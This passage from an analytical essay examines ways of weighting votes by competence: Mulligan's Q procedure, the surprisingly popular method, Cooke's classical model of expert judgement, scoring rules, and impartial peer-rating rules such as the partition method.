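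No human assigner favoured the party, but because its members make the same mistakes, the independent voters now lose credit under Q when they are right and the party is wrong, as they did under the biased assigner. Limiting each voter to twice the weight of any other was enough to contain him, but it fails here, because three people who vote together can outvote the other four if each has slightly over a third more weight than each of the four.

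The block does this damage because it is large compared with the number of independent voters. With 18 independent voters instead of four, the first round would correctly rank the others above the party members, at 70% to 61%. So Q could cope with a small clique in a large electorate. Political parties are a greater threat because their loyal supporters can make up a large share of the voters.

Shapley and Grofman's suggestion of weighting a bloc as a single voter would restore the 79.7%. Three identical voting records are easy to spot, but partial agreement is harder to interpret. Two independent voters who are each right 95% of the time agree in about 90% of elections, so frequent agreement can also be a sign of skill. An assigner would have to decide whether two people vote alike because they both know the answer or because they read the same newspaper. The same problem arises in medical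 testing, and *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examined how dependent errors affect estimates of this kind.

### Whether wrong estimates snowball

Mulligan considers the objection that an early wrong decision could give less competent voters more weight, and that their votes would then distort later estimates. He replies that this treats people as if they always voted correctly or always voted incorrectly, whereas competence is a probability of being right in any given election. He adds that Q could fail in this way only if a unanimous vote were no more likely, or barely more likely, to be right than wrong.

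This is a reasonable answer to the mirror-image error, but not to the example of the party, whose members are neither always right nor always wrong. All seven voters agree on the correct option 13.2% of the time and on the wrong one 0.4%, so a unanimous vote is right in 97% of cases. The group comfortably meets Mulligan's condition, but Q still gives the weakest voters control.

Mulligan recognises the problem in an extreme case. He says that if North Koreans are brainwashed, their votes are perfectly correlated with the despot's and add nothing to the group's judgement. He also notes that other theorists have extended Condorcet's theorem to voters who are not independent. But those results concern how a group's votes combine, and Q also relies on independence to identify competent voters.

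Shared interests can distort Q's results as badly as shared errors. Suppose a town with 60 northern residents and 40 southern ones holds a series of votes on where to put bus stops, and everyone always votes for their own end of town. Q would rate the northerners as always right and the southerners as always wrong, so it would give the southerners negative weights and count their votes in favour of northern stops. Baharad and colleagues suggest that their method could also help people with conflicting values reach a compromise, but they concede that negative weights would meet political and cultural resistance, and the southerners in this example would have good reason to resist.

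### Voting records and secrecy

Q requires a record of how each person voted, so Mulligan would give up the fully secret ballot. Britain's Electoral Commission or its American counterpart would keep a database of every citizen's votes. Mulligan argues that only authorised officials would see the records, so neighbours and candidates could not use them to intimidate or bribe anyone, and that better decisions might be worth some loss of secrecy. He also cites Mill, who distrusted the secret ballot because he thought it encouraged people to vote for their own narrow interests.

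The first defence does little to protect voters from the officials themselves. A hostile registrar in 1950s Louisiana, for example, could have misused such a list. The appeal to Mill also fits the proposal poorly, because Mill wanted voters to answer to the public, while Mulligan's database would reveal their choices only to the state. The second defence depends on Q producing better decisions, which is doubtful wherever large groups vote together.

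Mulligan would also keep the estimated competences secret, perhaps as classified information, so that nobody could boast of having more influence than a neighbour. He argues that hackers would threaten the scheme no more than they threaten any election that uses computers. But observers can recount paper ballots, while an auditor would need everyone's voting history to check a single voter's weight. Secrecy would also prevent the public from repeating the calculation. An official could therefore change the weights with less risk of discovery than an examiner who changed a published mark.

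Even honest officials would have to choose which votes to include in the record. Baharad and colleagues assume that a person's competence stays the same across a set of independent questions on a common topic, but Mulligan's database would combine presidential elections, referendums and mayoral elections. Someone might judge mayors well and treaties badly. Whoever decided which elections to group together could change that person's weight, and would therefore still be choosing a criterion of competence.

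### Voting with the expected majority

Baharad and colleagues hope that voters will not manipulate their own weights, because everyone benefits when each person's weight is correct. They cite a proof that under the best voting rule, people who only want the group to decide correctly have no reason to vote against their own judgement. The proof does not cover people who want a particular side to win.

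A voter could build up weight by voting with the majority on questions that do not interest him, then use it on one that does. Suppose a voter with a competence of 0.6 can use opinion polls to predict the winner 95% of the time. If he always votes for the predicted winner, the simple agreement score gives him a weight of 2.94, about seven times the 0.41 he should get based on his competence. He does not need to know his weight to do this, so keeping competences secret would not stop him.

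If many people deliberately copied the polls, the voting record would contain little independent judgement. People can also drift towards the majority without intending to. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites work by Lorenz and colleagues, who found that when group members could see each other's predictions, the predictions became more alike and the group's performance could get worse.

People with rare knowledge would have the most to lose by voting honestly. An engineer who knows that a popular bridge design is unsafe lowers her score each time she votes against it. Q can sometimes identify such a person from a long record, as it did with voter 7, but it doesn't help when people with no shared history vote on a new question.

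### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to recover an informed minority's answer from a single question. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. This method assigns no weights and needs no voting history.

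One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

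Weighting people by their confidence would not reliably produce the same result. Prelec and colleagues prove this with an idealised version of the Philadelphia question and another about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
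| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
| **Surprisingly popular answer** | **No** | **Yes** |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so any rule that used only votes and confidence would get one of them wrong. Voters' predictions of how others will vote distinguish the two questions. People who understand the question know roughly how many would say yes if the answer were yes, and how many if it were no, and their predictions fall between the two figures. The actual share of yes votes is therefore higher than they predict if the answer is yes, and lower if it is no.

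The researchers tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items where they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It reduced errors relative to majority vote most on state capitals, by 48%, and less on general knowledge, by 14%. On most general-knowledge items, people predicted a nearly even split, which left the method little room to overturn the majority.

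The art study shows how a majority vote can fail to use what the voters know. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

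*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* found that the method also did better than majority vote, media experts and a statistical rating system at forecasting American football results. The study describes its results as exploratory and in need of replication. All these tests used questions whose answers the researchers could eventually check. Prelec and colleagues also suggest using the method for disputes in history, law and public policy, where people would have to rely largely on theory to judge its accuracy.

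The method can deal with a voting bloc if everyone knows about it. Suppose three sevenths of a large electorate always follow their party, and everyone else is right 70% of the time. If the party wrongly backs "yes", "yes" gets 60% of the vote. If "yes" were correct, it would get 83%. People who know how the party votes will predict a share between these figures, so "yes" does worse than predicted and the method correctly chooses "no".

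The method can fail when voters share an error without knowing it. Suppose the same three sevenths have all learned from one textbook that the answer is "yes", which is wrong. People expect "yes" to get 70% of the vote if it is correct and 30% if it is not, and each thinks their own answer is 70% likely to be right. The average prediction for "yes" is then about 52%. Its actual share is still 60%, which is higher than predicted, so the method chooses the textbook's mistake.

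An ill-informed minority can also look like an informed one. Suppose 15% of people believe a conspiracy theory and expect 20% to agree with them, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is about 7%, less than the actual 15%, so the theory is surprisingly popular. The mathematical guarantee does not apply, because it requires people to know how common each answer would be if it were true. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be "wildly off-bat", but that people with more knowledge often know that others do not share it.

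Voters with a stake in the result could also lie about their predictions. Suppose 40% of people support an option and the average honest prediction is 45%, so the option loses. If all its supporters predict 0% instead, the average falls to 27% and the option wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. In an election, the reward would have to be worth more to voters than winning. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method assumes people do not act strategically, and uses some of its ideas to design a mechanism for voters who have preferences as well as information.

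The direct version of the method is hard to use in elections with several candidates, because it would ask each voter to predict the share of people choosing each possible ranking, and five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues found in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) that even a little information about predictions was enough to beat classical voting rules in their experiments. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reduces the burden further by asking people about only part of the ranking, and reports that the approach still works when voters only approve or reject options.

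## Weights earned on questions with known answers

Mulligan's Q procedure has to infer which past votes were correct. An assigner who can look up the correct answers can instead mark people's responses and give more weight to those who did well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built his classical model on this idea. Analysts have used it to estimate sea-level rise, volcanic hazards and the burden of disease from contaminated food.

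In Cooke's method, experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the assigner knows or will learn. They then answer the target questions, which existing data cannot settle. Seed questions can test judgement more directly than a political knowledge exam does. If partisans know the facts but misjudge their consequences, they will do badly on questions about consequences. This partly answers the demographic objection, as long as the seed questions resemble the target questions.

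### How the classical model sets weights

Experts give three numbers for each question. An expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below her first number, a 50% chance that it lies below her second and a 95% chance that it lies below her third. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the formulas that turn these answers into weights.

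1. **Calibration.** Let *p*ₖ be the probability of range *k*, and *s*ₖ the share of the *N* true values that fell in it. The assigner calculates *T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ), which is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck.
2. **Information.** This score is higher for narrower ranges. It is the average over the questions of Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), where *r*ₖ is the fraction of the whole scale that range *k* takes up.
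3. **Cut-off.** Anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen level gets no weight.
4. **Weight.** The assigner multiplies the two scores for everyone who remains and scales the products to add up to one. The group's forecast is the weighted average of its members' probability distributions.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each always gives 50 as the middle number, and the true values fall evenly on both sides of it.

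| Expert | 90% interval | True values inside it | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 to 75 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Ben | 40 to 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 36% |
| Cleo | 45 to 55 | 4 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 1% |

About nine of the ten known answers should fall inside a forecaster's 90% intervals. Cleo's forecasts are nearly five times as informative as Ana's, but her calibration score is about 300 times lower, so she has almost no influence. A calibration cut-off of 0.05 removes her and barely affects the others. A cut-off of 0.15 also removes Ben and leaves Ana to decide alone.

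Analysts therefore have to choose the cut-off. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, explain that proving the method rewards honesty requires a positive cut-off but does not determine its value. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits Simon French with the usual approach of choosing the level that gives the weighted group its best score on the seed questions. Cooke adds that some analysts instead set it low enough to give every expert some weight, which departs from the theory but has worked well in practice.

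Experts on real panels differ as much as these three. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Most of the weight can go to very few people, who are not always senior. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions before estimating patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Two surgical residents, still in training, received 93% of the weight. The pooled estimates ranged from 12% to 51% across cases, compared with 21% to 63% under equal weights. Weighting by seniority would probably have given the residents little say. Cooke wrote in Resources magazine that good forecasting does not correlate with experts' citations or status.

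### Tests on held-back questions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In all but one, Cooke's weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions used to set them. This is weak evidence because the weights were tested on the same questions that produced them, as in Mulligan's test of Q. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies. It adds that the comparison measured success by calibration multiplied by information, a measure that may itself have favoured Cooke's method.

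A proper test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers instead calculate weights from some of the seed questions and test the weighted group on the rest.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the method's advantage holds up in such a test. He held back one question at a time, and Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies and found a significant advantage with 28 studies but not with 40.

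Cooke objected that holding back one question at a time is biased against his method. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who predict coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If the assigner holds back one of the tails, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The pair then give the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Leaving out any other toss would likewise favour the expert who predicted it badly.

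In his reply to Clemen, Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. His weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of doing this well by luck at 0.0012, but that is the figure for 21 wins, and the figure for 20 is 0.0047, which is still small.

Two larger tests followed. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried nearly every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 45. Some of the 62 were parts of the same large study, so they were not fully independent. Colson and Cooke then used four fifths of the seed questions to set the weights and the remaining fifth to test them. Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and scored 1.44 times as high on average. The ratio was 3.36 on the questions used to set the weights, so more than half of the apparent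 advantage disappeared on new questions.

The remaining advantage came from narrower forecasts. When four fifths of the questions were used for training, the weighted group's calibration score was only about three quarters of the equally weighted group's, but its information score was twice as high. Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. An engineer who sets the height of a flood wall may prefer a wide range that contains the true value to a narrow one that misses it.

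A study with ten seed questions also leaves only two for this test, too few to reveal much overconfidence. Colson and Cooke reply that the shortage affects both methods equally, but it probably helps whichever group gives narrower ranges. When they used half the questions for testing, Cooke's weights did better in 22 of 33 studies, with an average ratio of 1.28.

The gain also varied widely. In one study the weighted group scored more than seven times as high as the equally weighted one, and in another it scored less than half as high. Weighting helped most when the panel had at least one well-calibrated expert, which makes sense, since weighting can't add good judgement that nobody on the panel has.

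Later studies examine single best guesses instead of ranges. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) used the equally weighted average of the experts' middle estimates as a baseline. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved on it by 46%, and using Cooke's weights raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) warns that some experts' errors are so extreme that an average of best guesses may not converge as more people join.

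*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and seed questions helped more when some models were unreliable. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed little gain from weighting unless competence varied a lot.

Cooke took part in many of these tests, so he has helped judge his own method. Colson and Cooke also report that different teams' programs give different results for the same data. Even so, the evidence moderately favours seed-question weights over equal weights for technical forecasts of this kind.

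### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project also selected people by their past performance. From more than 3,000 ordinary citizens who forecast current events, it picked a small group of "superforecasters". Colson and Cooke point out that this gave 98% of participants a weight of zero. The project won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence. The win suggests that the selection worked, but does not show how much of the success was due to it.

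When many people are scored, some will have good records by luck. Suppose 3,000 people each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, and they answer 50 questions. The top 60 would get about three quarters or more of them right, but would average about 60% on the next set. A good record therefore deserves much weight only if it predicts later performance.

Nane and Cooke tested whether differences between experts were just luck, using 6,761 forecasts from 49 studies. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which removed any effect of individual skill, and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. They concluded that some experts are more skilled than others at making best guesses close to the truth.

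Individual accuracy still doesn't measure what a person adds to the group. Budescu and Chen (2015) therefore proposed contribution weights, which compare the group's score with and without each person. Suppose two events both happen. Two forecasters each gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and a third gave them 0.4 and 0.8. Measured by average squared error, where lower is better, the first two each score 0.185 and the third scores 0.20. The group's average forecast scores 0.144. Removing the third person raises this to 0.185, while removing one of the first two lowers it slightly, to 0.141. The third person is the least accurate but the only one with a positive contribution, because the other two make the same mistakes as each other.

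Contribution weights thus help with shared error, where Q failed, but they can overcorrect. If the assigner kept only people with positive contributions, he would drop both twins, even though each is dispensable only while the other stays. That would leave the third person's 0.20, which is worse than the equal average. This matters less with thousands of forecasters, but it could matter on a committee of five.

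Weights based on past accuracy can also be slow to adapt. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) describes weather forecasts deliberately biased warm or cold. An earlier version of the weighting system could not quickly restore these forecasts' weight because they had performed poorly too often. The revised system lets a forecast "sleep" when it isn't in use. A person whose knowledge matters only in rare conditions, such as a banking crisis, could lose weight in the same way during the years before it is needed.

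### Scoring rules and the wish for influence

These methods assume that people report what they believe. Someone who wants more weight will report whatever earns the best score, so whether they report honestly depends on the scoring rule.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the assigner scores her by absolute error. If she honestly reports 0.7, she loses 0.3 when the event happens and 0.7 when it does not, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 1, she loses nothing when it happens and 1 when it does not. Her expected loss is then 0.30, so she does better by claiming to be certain.

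Squared error reverses this. An honest report of 0.7 now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a report of 1 still has an expected loss of 0.30. Any report other than 0.7 has a higher expected loss than the honest one. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report is always the single best one.

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) study what happens to a group when its experts care about their weight. They start with a standard procedure that chooses the option with more weight behind it and reduces each expert's weight in proportion to her loss. Suppose one of two equally weighted experts believes an event has a probability of 0.49 and the other believes it is certain. Their average is about 0.75, which favours the event. But if loss is measured by absolute error, the first expert reports 0 to protect her weight,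 and the result is a tie.

When experts are honest, the procedure's long-run loss is at most about twice the best expert's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that selfish experts can raise this to at least four times under absolute error. A better way of updating the weights restores honesty and limits the loss to about 3.4 times the best expert's, but no rule that rewards honesty can lower that limit to two. These are worst cases, and in simulations the rules that reward honesty did much better than the standard one. Under squared error, experts have no reason to lie.

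The problem also arises in practice. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error at the time, and that a pollster could lose business over a poor rating. They also cite evidence that weather forecasters aimed at the public report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because their audience dislikes unexpected rain.

Contribution weights do not reward honesty either, even when they use squared error. A forecaster maximises her expected contribution by moving the group's average as close as she can to her own belief. If she believes the probability is 0.7 and her two colleagues both report 0.5, she would have to report 1.1 to bring the average to 0.7, so she reports 1, the highest probability possible.

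A rule can reward honesty and still rank people in a questionable order. Nane and Cooke describe two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, with probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below one half and on 99% of the days with forecasts above it. The second gets a much better squared-error score, even though his probabilities are badly off. Cooke takes this as a reason to score calibration separately. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be right on 99% of days with the second forecaster and 75% with the first. An assigner who chooses between these two ways of scoring also chooses which forecaster gets more weight.

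Clemen asked whether experts have a reason to be honest on each question, and part of the answer is that the classical model rewards honesty only over a long series of questions. It doesn't reward honesty on the target questions if experts can tell which those are. An expert who owns shares in a dam builder could answer the seed questions carefully, earn most of the weight and then understate the risk that the dam will fail. Her weight is already fixed, and it may be decades before anyone learns the true risk.

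### Who picks the questions

Seed questions remove the assigner's opinion about which answers are correct, but he still decides what to ask. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer nobody knows at the time but somebody will know later. Analysts often use questions with existing answers instead. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, an independent facilitator wrote seed questions about past price changes, and the experts' answers determined their influence over forecasts of future ones. Past price changes were a sensible subject, but they favoured people who knew how prices behaved in ordinary times over those who understood how an unusual event like Brexit might affect them.

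An assigner can change the weights a great deal by changing only the mix of subjects. Suppose a trade specialist gets 80% of trade questions and 60% of farming questions right, and a farming specialist does the reverse. If eight of ten seed questions concern trade, the trade specialist can expect a score of 76% and the farming specialist 64%. Their log-odds weights are 1.15 and 0.58, so the trade specialist has twice the influence. If eight of the ten concern farming, the weights swap. The marking is honest in both cases, and an assigner who sincerely thinks trade matters most will ask mostly about trade.

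Calibration scores can also mislead when the seed questions are related, because one event can push all the answers in the same direction. Suppose ten seed questions ask about food prices in ten countries in the same year, and a war makes all of them rise unexpectedly fast. An expert who is normally well calibrated might find eight true values between her middle and top numbers and two above the top, which would give her a calibration score of 0.002. A colleague who always overestimates price rises might find the true values spread evenly on both sides of his middle numbers and score 0.55. His score would be about 270 times hers because his usual mistake happened to fit that year.

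Calleo simulated panels of perfectly calibrated experts. Only about 5% should score below 0.05, but 68% did when 100 questions were closely related. In three real studies, Calleo's baseline estimates suggest that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. No statistical correction can fully solve the problem, because all the experts face the same true values. If everyone's forecasts were too low, we cannot tell from the data whether the experts were biased or the year was unusual.

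The usual software has a setting that lets an analyst treat the seed questions as if there were fewer of them. Cooke and a colleague discouraged analysts from using it to steer results. For example, counting the ten questions in the earlier example as five lowers Ana's weight from 63% to 35% and raises Ben's from 36% to 52% and Cleo's from 1% to 12%. Calleo shows that the same setting roughly corrects for related questions, and gives a way to estimate its proper value. An analyst who adopts that procedure before seeing the scores has less room to favour anyone.

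The assigner also decides how long to wait for answers. A short wait excludes questions that take years to settle, such as whether a reform raised wages ten years later, which favours people who are good at short-term forecasts. The assigner can also help a favourite if he is free to choose when to stop the test. Suppose he compares two equally able people on ten questions, each of which only one of them gets right. His favourite has a 17% chance of finishing at least three ahead. If he can stop after any question, the chance that his favourite has such a lead at some point is 34%.

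### Long-range and moral questions

Testing weights on held-back seed questions shows only that skill carries over to similar questions from the same field. An expert who is good at one task can still be poor at a closely related one. Nane and Cooke found only a weak link between making accurate best guesses and giving well-calibrated ranges (a rank correlation of about 0.25 in absolute value), although the same experts gave both for the same questions.

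Knowing a subject does not guarantee skill at forecasting it. IFP, an American think tank, cites Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which found that specialists on a region predicted its future not much better than random guessing would. That is a reason to check forecasts instead of trusting credentials, but it also means that assuming success in one area will extend to another is risky.

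Jones, the patient with four interns and a specialist, has to judge whether the specialist's 75% accuracy on past cases also holds for his illness. If it does, weighting her vote correctly makes the group 2.9 percentage points more likely to be right than a simple majority would be. If his illness is so unusual that she is no better than an intern, at 60%, the same weights make the group 4.6 points less likely to be right. He should use them only if he thinks there is more than about a 62% chance that her advantage carries over.

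For a forecast of next year's food prices, that chance may well be high enough. For forecasts several decades ahead, such as those of the risks from AI, hardly anyone has a track record on similar questions. The assigner can use short-term questions instead, but nobody will know whether they were a good substitute until long after the decision. He could also look for agreement among experts, but *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) concludes from panels whose answers were later checked that such agreement does not predict how well a panel performs.

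Moral questions are harder still, because waiting will not settle whether, for example, a hospital should treat the youngest patients first, even if that question has a correct answer. An assigner who wrote moral seed questions would have to mark them by his own views, so he would again be weighting people by how much they agree with him. He could use seed questions for the factual parts, such as how many patients of each age would survive, and give more weight on those parts to people who estimate survival well. But their skill at estimating survival doesn't give them a better claim than anyone else to decide who should be treated first.

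## Letting voters rate each other or vote on the criterion

Questions with known answers are of little help in moral disputes or forecasts several decades ahead, and somebody still has to choose the questions. A group could try to do without an outside assigner by having its members rate each other's competence, or by having them vote on what competence means and letting officials apply the definition. Both methods spread the power to set weights among the people whose votes will be weighted, all of whom have a stake in the result.

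### Impartial rules

A member who cannot rate herself can still help herself by marking down her closest rival. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, call this covert partiality. An impartial rule prevents it because nobody's report can change their own weight. A member who cares only about her own weight then gains nothing by either lying or being honest, so the rule relies on people telling the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

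De Clippel and his co-authors study how to divide a sum of money, but their method can also divide voting weight. Suppose Nora, Omar and Priya each say how much weight the other two deserve relative to each other. A member's share is 1 ÷ (1 + *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the other two members' shares as multiples of hers. Each multiple comes from the member who is not being compared. Omar thinks Priya deserves twice as much as Nora, and Priya thinks Omar deserves the same as Nora. Nora therefore gets 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1), or 25%, whatever she says. If she says Priya deserves twice as much as Omar, the three opinions are consistent, and Omar gets 25% and Priya 50%.

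Suppose Nora says instead that Omar deserves twice as much as Priya. Omar then gets 40% and Priya about 29%, while Nora still gets 25%, so the shares add up to only 94%. If the shares were money, the missing 6% would be wasted, but in a vote only relative weight matters, so Nora's 25 points out of 94 are worth 27% of the total. She has gained influence by creating a disagreement, so the rule is no longer impartial.

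De Clippel and colleagues prove that three people cannot avoid this problem if the rule must also respect unanimous opinions, but four or more can. Their rule divides the total into equal parts, one for each member. For each part, it ignores a different member's opinion and divides the part among the others. She receives whatever is left over, which she could not influence.

### The partition method

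Sometimes a group only needs to decide which members should have an extra vote. It could give the extra votes to those with the most endorsements, but members would then have a reason not to endorse their rivals. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, prove that any impartial rule, meaning one that removes this incentive, must either use chance or sometimes pick only people with no endorsements when somebody else has one.

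The proof counts how often the rule picks each person. Suppose Nora, Omar and Priya must pick two of themselves. When nobody endorses anybody, the rule has to leave someone out, say Nora. Consider the four cases in which Omar and Priya each either endorse Nora or endorse nobody, and Nora endorses nobody. Nora has the only endorsements in three of these cases, so a sensible rule picks her in exactly those three. Omar's endorsement cannot affect whether the rule picks him, so the cases in which it picks him come in pairs that differ only in his endorsement, and their number is even. The same is true of Priya. The three counts therefore add up to an odd number, but they should add up to eight, because the rule fills two places in each of the four cases.

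The partition method gets around this by drawing lots. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, analyse the version that picks one winner:

1. Toss a coin for each member to divide the group into two halves.
2. Count only the endorsements that members of the first half give to members of the second.
3. Pick the member of the second half with the most.

Only endorsements by the first half count, and the winner must come from the second half, so nobody can influence their own chances. When there are several winners, each half chooses its share of them from the other half.

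Suppose the most popular member has 40 endorsements. She has an even chance of being in the second half, and on average half of her supporters will be in the first. If she is in the second half, the winner has at least as many counted endorsements as she does, which is 20 on average. Because this happens half the time, the winner averages at least ten endorsements overall, a quarter of the maximum. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) extends this guarantee to groups that limit who can win together, such as by allowing at most two people from each department.

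No impartial rule for choosing one person can guarantee that the winner's expected number of endorsements is more than half the highest number anyone receives. Suppose Nora and Omar are the only members and endorse each other. At least one of them, say Omar, wins with a probability of no more than a half. If he withdraws his endorsement of Nora, his chance must stay the same because the rule is impartial, even though he is now the only person with an endorsement. Fischer and Klimm found a randomised rule that guarantees a half.

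The guarantee improves when voters choose many people. To choose 1,000, Alon and colleagues would split the voters into about ten groups and pick 100 people from each, counting only endorsements from the other nine. Each person would then lose about a tenth of her endorsements.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, propose another method, which divides the members into districts. Each member nominates one other person, and anyone nominated by a majority of her own district becomes a local winner. The nominations of members who are not local winners then decide between the local winners. But Holzman and Moulin also prove that no impartial rule for a single prize can guarantee both that someone nominated by everyone else wins and that someone nominated by nobody does not.

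Having two halves of a group rate each other to set voting weights has further drawbacks. In a group of 20, each member would receive about ten ratings instead of 19, which makes the random error in her average rating about 40% larger. Each half also needs a fixed share of the total weight, because otherwise members could increase their own half's share by rating the other half harshly. If the two most able members are in the same half, which happens 47% of the time with equal halves, they have to compete for the same share.

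These drawbacks may be worth accepting where people compete directly. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) mentions criticism that applicants could manipulate the peer-review schemes that American and European research funders were considering.

### Two camps that favour their own

Impartial rules remove a member's incentive to lie for her own benefit, but not for her friends' benefit. Two researchers in different halves can agree to endorse each other. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey, cites work on "collusion rings" among computer science authors and reviewers. Alon and colleagues prove that no rule that protects against every such coalition can guarantee much more than a lottery does. If 100 people choose ten of themselves, a random draw guarantees 10% of the best possible total of endorsements, and a coalition-proof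 rule can guarantee at most about 10.1%.

People can also favour their own side without agreeing to. Suppose an organisation has two equally competent camps, one with 60% of the members and the other with 40%. Everyone sincerely gives each person in their own camp five points and each person in the other camp one point.

If *x* is the larger camp's share of the total weight and ratings count in proportion to current weight, its share after the next round is

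(0.6 + 2.4*x*) ÷ (2.6 + 0.8*x*).

The larger camp's share rises from 60% towards 75%, at which point the formula returns the same share that is put into it. The table also shows what happens if each member divides a fixed budget of points in the same proportions.

| Larger camp's share of the weight | Unlimited points | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| After one round | 66% | 62% |
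| After two rounds | 70% | 64% |
| After five rounds | 74% | 66% |
| In the long run | 75% | 66% |

At 75%, each member of the larger camp has twice the weight of each member of the smaller one. The larger camp could already win any simple majority vote, so the change matters mainly when some of its members disagree with it. To win with these weights, the smaller camp must persuade more than a third of the larger camp, compared with more than a sixth when votes are equal.

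The smaller camp would do worse by being fair. If its members gave everyone three points while the larger camp carried on as before, the larger camp's share would rise to 84% with unlimited points. Fair-minded people therefore lose influence to partisans and have a reason to become partisan too.

If everyone's ratings counted equally, the larger camp would get 66% after the first round and stay there, because its extra weight would not feed back into later ratings. The fixed-budget version has the same limit, although its weights do feed back. Abramowitz and Mattei mention an older proposal that resembles this version. In that proposal, experts rate each other, and their final weights come from a calculation like the one Google's founders used to rank web pages.

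### Karma on LessWrong

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, uses something like peer rating. Users vote on each other's posts and comments, and the votes an author receives add up to a score called karma. Users with more karma have stronger votes, so they also have more say in how much karma others receive. The difference is clearest in "strong" votes, which users can cast when they feel strongly. A strong vote has been worth 3 points from a user with 100 karma, 6 from one with 1,000 and 9 from one with 10,000, up to a maximum of 16.

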